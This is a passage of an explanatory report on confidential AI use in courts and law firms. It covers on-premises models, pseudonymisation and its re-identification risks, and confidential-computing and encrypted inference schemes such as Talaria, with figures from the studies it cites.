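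The results also do not show that ChatTF refuses this often. Llama 3.3, its main internal model, has 70 billion parameters, almost nine times as many as the largest model in the study. Apertus comes in versions of 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Brunner's slides do not specify which the court runs. Larger models may handle context better, but that would need testing. The researchers used published judgments, and the confidential files behind them are often more graphic, so refusals could be more common in daily work.

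The study did not compare these models with hosted ones, which also refuse some legal work and may flag it for human review. It showed that the choice of model and the wording of a prompt can matter a great deal. A court can easily change both, by switching to a model that refuses less or leaving out the introduction. A model on the court's own servers also will not suddenly behave differently because a provider updated it.

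### The same legal assistant in the cloud and on-premises

A legal assistant from Uzbekistan allows a more direct comparison because it runs both in the cloud and on-premises. *Cloud and On-Premises Deployment of Uzbek Legal RAG via Targeted Retriever Fine-Tuning* (Danielyan, Avetisyan and Davtyan, 2026) describes how it answers questions about Uzbek legislation. A search model finds up to 50 relevant passages, and a language model writes an answer from them. Most customers use the cloud service. Clients whose legal data must stay on their own systems get a version built entirely from open-weight models.

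The developers tested different combinations on 504 questions for which legal experts had written or approved the answers. Another AI model scored each generated answer from 0 to 1.

| Language model | Search model | Overall score | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (the cloud service) | Google's, hosted | 0.850 | 0.831 |
| Gemma 4 31B, open-weight | Google's, hosted | 0.803 | 0.679 |
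| Gemma 4 31B, open-weight | The developers' own, local | 0.724 | 0.534 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B, open-weight (the on-premises version) | The developers' own, local | 0.671 | 0.563 |

Clients who keep their data on their own systems therefore lose 0.179 points. The table shows roughly where the loss comes from. Replacing Google's language model with the best open one lowers the score by 0.047, and giving up Google's search model as well lowers it by another 0.079. The last 0.053 is lost because the developers chose Qwen, which is faster, over the more accurate Gemma. The split would differ somewhat if the changes were made in another order, but most of the loss here does not come from the open language model itself.

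The developers chose Qwen because it uses only about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each word it produces. On an H200, a powerful data-centre card, Qwen typically began to answer after 2.4 seconds and finished after 29.7. Gemma began after 14.7 seconds and finished after 63.9. The developers timed only the on-premises candidates, so we can't tell from these figures how much faster the cloud service is.

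The loss of completeness may be the most serious for a lawyer, because a missing exception to a rule is harder to notice than an invented citation. The on-premises version scored only slightly worse than the cloud service at avoiding invented content (0.710 against 0.772), but it left out much more.

Google's language model cost $21.72 for all 504 questions, or about 4 cents each. If 210 judges and clerks each asked 20 such questions every working day, it would cost roughly $3,600 a month, less than the salary of one engineer to maintain a local system. A court of this size is therefore unlikely to save money by running its own model. Danielyan and colleagues warn that these prices do not apply to an institution's own hardware, where the cost depends mainly on how many users a machine can serve at once.

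The developers improved their local search model by training it partly on 7,000 question-and-passage pairs from answers that cloud users had rated positively. Users of the on-premises version send nothing back, so the developers cannot learn from them in the same way. But a court that runs its own system can collect its own users' ratings.

The small differences between scores are not reliable, because the AI judge agreed only moderately well with human experts on a sample of 52 answers. Uzbek has much less digital text than German or French, so a European court might lose less. It would still have to test the whole system, because comparing language models alone would miss the part of the loss that comes from search.

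### Why a court may be further behind than three months

Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) estimates that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed models on 3 December 2026. Raschka calculated this from the benchmark scores of the testing company Artificial Analysis.

The three-month lag applies only to an institution that can run the best open model and replaces it as soon as a better one appears. That lag would be a small sacrifice for confidentiality, but Llama 3.3, ChatTF's main model in Brunner's 2026 presentation, dates from December 2024.

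Memory is one reason for the difference. To answer at a useful speed, a model has to fit in the memory of the court's graphics cards. In a common compressed form, each parameter takes up 4 bits, so a model with 8 billion parameters needs 4 gigabytes, one with 70 billion needs 35, and one with a trillion, the size of some leading open models, needs 500. The card in the over-refusal study has 24 gigabytes and an H200 has 141. A court could run the smallest of these models on a good desktop computer, but it would need at least four H200 cards for the largest, not counting the memory needed for the documents or for many people working at once.

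The delay grows because public bodies buy hardware slowly and a careful court tests a new model in all its working languages before it lets judges use it. An older model can still be good enough for translation or for turning a statement into indirect speech, and the Swiss court has excluded the drafting for which a stronger model might help most. The delay would matter much more to a law firm that wants a model to find the flaw in a technical expert report.

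Courts can't avoid the gap by building a general model from scratch. According to Brunner's slides, training a 70-billion-parameter model takes more than 2,000 GPUs and about 3 million GPU hours. His department wants to work with the Swiss AI Initiative, a national research programme, on a "Swiss Justice Base Model" that would be trained on court decisions and legal scholarship. The advantages he lists include lower costs and independence from foreign companies and from the values built into their models. The savings are more plausible if many courts use the model than if one court pays for it.

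### Risks inside the court's own walls

When a court runs a model locally, the provider's staff can't read sealed files, but the court's own administrators still might. They may be able to open any judge's chats, including questions that reveal how the judge is leaning before the decision is public. A court needs to limit that access and record each use of it, as good providers do, and someone other than the administrators should review the record.

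The court also has to maintain the software around the model. The flaw at Filevine exposed files through this kind of software, and a court that builds its own has no supplier to find and fix such flaws. Keeping the system off the public internet helps, but it doesn't stop an intruder who has taken over a clerk's computer. If only a few people at the court understand the system, a security update may have to wait until one of them is available.

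Stored chats also remain a problem. A court needs some record of use to investigate a leak, and examples of good answers if it wants to specialise its model. If it trains the model on chats about sealed cases, the model might later repeat a detail to someone at the court who has no right to see it. The court therefore needs its own deletion dates and training rule, both of which it would otherwise have negotiated with a provider.

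A weak internal model, like a ban on cloud tools, can lead staff to use private accounts. ChatTF's grey chats give staff a supervised alternative for text that is not sensitive.

### Which courts could do the same

Running its own model is realistic for a supreme court or a national court service that already manages its own IT, has sensitive files and can pay several specialists. Other high courts are also investing in AI. Germany's Federal Fiscal Court is developing and testing language models to support its judges, under the name BFH-GPT, according to Deutscher EDV-Gerichtstag's *Einsatz von Large Language Modellen im Bundesfinanzhof »BFH-GPT«* (2026). franceinfo's *Face à l'explosion des contentieux administratifs, le Conseil d'Etat débloque six millions* reports that France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, has released €6 million for AI tools. But having its own product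 name or a large budget doesn't guarantee that a court's text stays on its computers, as ChatTF's grey chats show.

A district court with a handful of judges would do better to share a system than to pay for its own version. Swiss federal offices may have paid for such duplicates. The Swiss Federal Audit Office's *Audit of the synergies in the use of artificial intelligence* (2025) counted 21 AI chatbots in the federal administration.

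Sharing a model between courts may threaten judicial independence in ways that a court running its own model avoids. If a justice ministry operates the computers, judges hearing tax or immigration appeals enter their questions into a system run by the government, which is a party to those cases. If a higher court operates them, its administrators might see how a lower court's judge reasoned in a case now under appeal. Storing each court's data separately, encrypted with keys that only that court holds, would reduce both problems, although the shared model still has to process the text in readable form.

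A small court that cannot join a shared system could use an 8-billion-parameter model for translations and first summaries, running it on one desktop computer with no internet connection. Before relying on the model, the court would need to test it on real files from its criminal and family cases, in every language the court uses and with the introductions its clerks actually type.

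## Hiding the text from the provider: pseudonymised judgments and confidential inference

A court or law firm that cannot run a strong model itself may still be able to use a hosted one without giving the provider readable text about an identifiable person. It can use pseudonymisation software to replace identifying details before sending the text. This works with any hosted model but often leaves people recognisable. Another option is confidential inference, which hides the text from the provider while the model processes it. This can hide the whole text, but only if the provider builds its service to support it.

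### What remains after the names are gone

Suppose a lawyer wants a model to assess this invented claim:

> On 14 March 2025 Helen Marsh, harbour master at Tarrow, lost her left hand when a winch started during a repair. Her employer, Tarrow Port Ltd, had hired Kestrel Marine to do the work. Dr Amin doubts that she will work on boats again.

The lawyer's software replaces the names of people and companies and keeps a list of the replacements:

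> On 14 March 2025 PERSON-1, harbour master at Tarrow, lost her left hand when a winch started during a repair. Her employer, COMPANY-1, had hired COMPANY-2 to do the work. PERSON-2 doubts that she will work on boats again.

When the answer comes back, the software uses the list to restore the names. Anyone in Tarrow could restore them without it:

| Remaining fact | How it helps to identify Marsh | Why the lawyer needs it |
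|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2025 | Leads to that week's local news | To check whether the claim is in time |
| Tarrow | Limits the search to one town | To find the port's safety record |
| Harbour master | A small port has only one | To estimate lost earnings |
| Loss of the left hand | Confirms the match | To estimate damages |

The town and the profession alone are enough to identify the person. The lawyer could write that "a port employee lost a hand in 2025", but this would leave the model little detail for analysing time limits or earnings. She could also shift every date by the same secret number of days. This preserves the intervals, but if a law changed between the real and shifted dates, the model may apply the wrong version.

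### The Swiss study of 2023

Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus (2023), in *Anonymity at Risk?*, tested whether language models could name the people in anonymised decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. Switzerland had already registered at least 18 requests for a change of name after convicted people were re-identified without AI.

The researchers gave several models 7,673 rulings from 2019 and asked for names. Only the court knew the answers, so it checked the plausible guesses. The models identified one person. GPT-4, the strongest model, was given only the 50 rulings for which other models had made the most plausible guesses, and it answered that the person's name was not in the text. That may have been caution rather than inability, since GPT-4 got at least part of the name right 71% of the time on Wikipedia biographies with the name removed.

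In a second experiment, the researchers used seven rulings in which they had already identified the person by hand. They collected about 100 news articles on each ruling and added 1,000 unrelated articles. A search program then picked the passages most similar to the ruling. With these passages, GPT-4 gave at least part of the person's name for five of the seven rulings and GPT-3.5 for four, but each model gave the full name only once.

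Nyffenegger and colleagues concluded that the risk was minimal for now in the vast majority of cases. That was a reasonable conclusion from their results, but it depended on how hard it was to find the right articles. The researchers had found the articles themselves, whereas models can now search the web.

### Re-identification by models that can search the web

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) studied 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their real names. The researchers had a model summarise each user's posts, removed names and other direct identifiers, and gave the result to an AI agent with web search. The agent correctly named 226 people, or 67%, and named the wrong person 25 times. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The researchers acknowledge that people who link their accounts to their names are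 easier to find than most.

Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, tested how well removal tools protect against such agents. They used 53 of 1,250 interview transcripts, selecting those in which an earlier attack had found good evidence of the speaker's identity. After Presidio, Microsoft's open-source tool for removing identifiers, processed these transcripts, agents still identified 26 to 40 of the speakers, depending on the model. Their own method, which also rewrites revealing context, reduced this to between zero and seven and kept 72% to 76% of the information they measured.

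These rates would be lower for randomly chosen transcripts, because the researchers picked ones known to be vulnerable. Neither study used court files. There may be less information online about a party to a lawsuit than about a scientist with published papers, but news reports of a serious accident or crime often give the same date, place and injury as the file.

The rewriting method also has a drawback for confidential files. It first has a model with web search read the original text to find which details identify the person. A law firm would have to run that model itself, and the search queries could still reveal the case to a search company.

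A pseudonymised extract from a published judgment can be traced more simply, by searching for its wording. *Protecting De-identified Documents from Search-based Linkage Attacks* (2025) uses judgments of the European Court of Human Rights to examine how many phrases in a de-identified document still lead back to the original. If the judgment is online with the names in it, one distinctive sentence in the extract a lawyer sends may be enough to find the judgment.

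Text that seems anonymous on release can also become identifiable as other information accumulates (*AgentDoxx*, 2026). If Marsh gives a newspaper interview a year later, its details could identify her in a copy kept in a chat history, but not in one the provider deleted after 30 days.

### How much the removal tools miss

These studies assume that the tool finds the names. In *Redakto*, Saha, Röhr and Bießmann (2026) trained three models to detect identifiers in German legal documents and reported that the models found 94% to 96% of them. This is slightly better than the rate for the Swiss court's own tool for published judgments. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (2026) treats about 95% as a practical benchmark for clinical notes.

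The legal figure is less reassuring than it looks, because it does not show what share of people's names the models missed. It is an average over 12 types of identifier, and each type counts equally, however often it occurs. The dataset was also not made for testing privacy tools. Only about a quarter of its labelled items are people, places and organisations. The rest are legal references such as statutes and court decisions.

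Even a tool that really removes 95% of identifiers will miss several in a long document. The human rights judgments that Saha and colleagues used in another test contained 86 identifiers on average, so the tool would leave about four in a typical judgment. If misses were independent, the chance of removing all 86 would be 0.95^86, or about 1%. One miss can undo many correct replacements, because a single surviving "Marsh" next to PERSON-1 reveals who PERSON-1 is everywhere else.

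Tools do worse when a name appears in an unusual form. *RAT-Bench* (2026) found that conventional tools often fail on names and addresses that are spelled out, while tools based on large language models perform better. Court transcripts contain such text because witnesses are often asked to spell their names for the record.

### What the placeholders cost

*On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues, 2026) compares five models' scores on eleven tests, using the original text and a version with names replaced by numbered placeholders. With placeholders, scores on several tests typically fell by less than five percentage points, but they fell by 22 to 47 points on a test that required answering from retrieved documents. The more capable models lost the most, and telling the model about the placeholders did not help. Numbered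 placeholders worked much better than replacing every name with the same blank, because they kept different people distinct.

The study tested older models, such as GPT-4o mini, and none of the tests involved legal work. The retrieval result still matters to lawyers, because many legal products answer questions by searching a case file. The software numbered names consistently within each document. A firm that processes a whole file needs one list of pseudonyms for all of it, or the same doctor may be PERSON-2 in a letter and PERSON-5 in a statement.

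Saha and colleagues found almost no loss on a task closer to law. They trained models to predict from the text of a case whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation. Removing identifiers lowered the scores by at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. But making a yes-or-no prediction is much less demanding than writing advice. *LLM-Redactor* (2026) reports a small test of written answers in which an AI judge preferred the answer generated from the original prompt 75% to 80% of the time.

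The loss therefore depends on the task. Marsh's lawyer can probably get a good explanation of an employer's liability for a contractor's mistake without naming anyone, but a damages estimate needs the facts that identify her.

### Why the text remains personal data

Under the GDPR, data is personal if it relates to someone who can be identified by means reasonably likely to be used. The law firm holds the list that turns PERSON-1 back into Helen Marsh, so the pseudonymised text is still personal data in the firm's hands. The firm needs a legal basis for using it and must keep it secure. Storing the list separately reduces the risk, and the GDPR encourages this, but the GDPR still applies to the text.

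Pseudonymised data is not necessarily personal data for the provider, even if it is for the firm. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a dispute between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board, that this depends on whether the recipient can realistically identify the person. The case concerned the parallel rules for EU institutions, which define personal data in the same way. A provider that receives "PERSON-1, harbour master at Tarrow" would struggle to argue that it cannot identify the person, since a web search costs a few dollars at most. The firm should keep its processor contract in place.

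American ethics rules use a similar test. The official comments to Model Rule 1.6 let a lawyer discuss a case as a hypothetical if there is no reasonable likelihood that the listener can work out who the client is.

A firm that relies on pseudonymisation has to trust the tool that removes identifying details, the people who can open the list matching pseudonyms to names, and whoever checks the text before it goes out. It also has to pseudonymise the document before a hosted model receives it. Redakto can be installed on a firm's own computers, and AI assistants can call it as a tool. But if a hosted assistant passes Redakto a document to clean, the assistant's provider has already received the original.

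Courts have long used tools to remove identifying details from judgments before publication. The Swiss court also uses such a tool on prompts to outside models, but it still bans sending them confidential text.

### Protected hardware and remote attestation

A hosted model normally needs readable text, so whoever controls the computer can read that text from its memory. Confidential computing uses processors that encrypt a protected machine's memory while it runs, with keys that the cloud company's staff and software cannot obtain. The protected machine is usually a virtual machine, a section of a larger computer that behaves like a separate computer.

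Before sending anything, the customer needs evidence that such a machine really exists, which remote attestation provides. The processor calculates a digital fingerprint of the software in the protected machine and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The customer's computer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one it expects. If someone has changed the software, the fingerprints differ and the customer's computer sends nothing.

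Attestation proves which program is running but not that the program is safe. Someone the customer trusts has to examine the code and re-examine it after each update.

The simplest design puts the whole model inside the protected machine. This suits an open-weight model, because its parameters are already public. Makers of closed models, however, want to keep their parameters off machines that customers control. Running a separate copy of a large model for every customer also takes a great deal of memory.

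### How Talaria divides the work

*Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes Talaria, a system that hides the customer's text from the provider and the model's parameters from the customer. The researchers are from universities and Tencent, which sells cloud services.

Talaria relies on the fact that a language model alternates between two kinds of calculation. The heavy kind multiplies numbers that represent the text by the model's parameters. The lighter kind, such as working out which words in a passage bear on each other, does not use the parameters directly. Talaria leaves the heavy kind on the provider's ordinary GPUs and moves the rest into a protected machine controlled by the customer:

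1. The customer checks the protected machine by remote attestation and opens an encrypted connection to it.
2. The protected machine sends the GPUs a set of numbers called the public base. The GPUs multiply it by the parameters and return the result, which the machine stores.
3. The customer sends the prompt. The protected machine decrypts it and turns its tokens, the word fragments that a model works with, into numbers.
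4. The machine disguises these numbers by adding a mask, which it makes by multiplying the public base by fresh secret numbers.
5. The GPUs multiply the disguised numbers by the parameters and return the result.
6. The machine subtracts the mask's share of the result, does the lighter calculations and repeats the exchange for the next layer of the model.
7. After the last layer, the machine picks the next token. When the answer is complete, it sends the answer to the customer in encrypted form.

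To see why the subtraction works, suppose the text is the pair of numbers (7, 2) and the provider's secret parameters are 3 and 4. The correct result is 7 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 29. For the public base (1, 1), the provider returns 1 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 7. The protected machine cannot work out the parameters from this result, since 2 and 5 would also give 7.

The machine now picks the secret number 40, so the mask is (40, 40) and the provider receives (47, 42). It returns 47 × 3 + 42 × 4 = 309. The machine subtracts the mask's contribution, 40 × (3 + 4) = 280, and gets 29. The provider has done the multiplication without seeing 7 or 2.

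### What the tests measured

Huang and colleagues tried to reconstruct the text from the numbers that reach the GPUs. Without protection, their main attack recovered about 97.5% of the tokens in prompts and answers. With Talaria, it recovered 1.34% of prompt tokens and 1.25% of answer tokens. An earlier design, which protects the prompt but generates the answer outside the protected machine, left 97.5% of answer tokens recoverable.

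With the same settings, the model gave the same answers with Talaria as without it, token for token. This is an advantage over pseudonymisation, since the model works with the original details, such as the harbour master, the town and the date.

Talaria scaled better than running a separate copy of the model for each customer. It also produced the first token sooner than the other protected designs, although none of them can process several customers' prompts together as an ordinary service does. The prompts in that speed test were only 64 to 256 tokens long, while a 60-page witness statement might have 40,000. The computation that relates words to each other grows roughly with the square of the prompt's length, and Talaria does it in the protected machine, so these results are a poor guide to its speed on long legal documents.

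The small example also shows a possible weakness in the mask. The provider receives (47, 42) and knows that the mask added the same amount to both numbers, so it can tell that the text's first number is 5 larger than its second. The paper's appendix warns that a mask must not be confined to a publicly known pattern, because an attacker could then recover part of the text's numbers exactly. Yet the main design builds each mask from a public base that is too small to cover every possibility, and the base has to be small to keep the parameters secret. The paper does not reconcile these two requirements.

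In *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) broke the protection of model parameters in another system that reuses a small set of masks, but they did not test Talaria. The 1.34% figure shows that one good attack failed. A firm should want to see the results of an attack designed around the public base before relying on that figure.

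### Whom a Talaria customer must still trust

The customer has to trust the chip makers, whose keys make attestation possible, and the software in the protected machine. The customer controls that machine, but the provider may allow only approved software on it so that the customer cannot extract the model's parameters.

Talaria also assumes that the provider follows the procedure but tries to learn what it can. The researchers exclude physical attacks on the hardware and attacks that exploit clues such as timing. Under these assumptions, Talaria protects text against a curious employee or a warrant for the provider's records, but perhaps not against a government order to alter the system.

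The test data consisted of image descriptions, Wikipedia articles, patient notes and AI-generated text, so the results do not cover court files. The patient notes are the closest to a sensitive legal document, and the attack recovered about 1.5% of their tokens.

A law firm cannot add Talaria to an existing model API, because the provider has to divide the model's computation. A provider that cannot read prompts also cannot check them for misuse, so it would need another way to detect misuse, such as monitoring logs that the customer holds. Huang and colleagues tested only open-weight models, and a firm can run those more simply by renting a protected machine with a GPU and running the entire model inside it, without masks.

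### Computing on text that stays encrypted

Fully homomorphic encryption removes the need to trust special hardware. The customer encrypts the text and keeps the key. The provider computes on the encrypted data and returns an encrypted answer that only the customer can decrypt.

*An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is slow. The encrypted form takes up far more space than the original numbers, and every operation on it requires more computation. The paper's method can only add, multiply and shift encrypted numbers. A language model also needs division and exponentials, which the program has to approximate with long chains of additions and multiplications. After a limited number of multiplications, the program must refresh the encrypted data with a slow step called bootstrapping.

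Their program took 366.4 seconds to process 128 tokens, about 100 words, with Llama 3 8B on an H100, a data-centre GPU. Two months later, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported 94.5 seconds for the same model and number of private tokens on one H100. Using eight GPUs reduced this to 25.3 seconds. The speedup was less than fourfold partly because the GPUs have to exchange data.

These times cover only reading the prompt. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) reports just under 100 seconds for each token of the answer. At that speed, a one-page summary of 500 tokens would take almost 14 hours, even though the model is small enough for a court to run on a good desktop computer. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) concluded that protected hardware was the only practical way to secure a hosted model, and the 2026 figures do not change that for legal work.

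The customer must still trust the encryption software and trust the provider to run the calculation correctly. Fan and colleagues assume that the provider does so, and they treat the length of the text as public. If the provider ran a cheaper model or returned a wrong result, it would learn nothing about Marsh's accident, but her lawyer might not notice that the answer was wrong.
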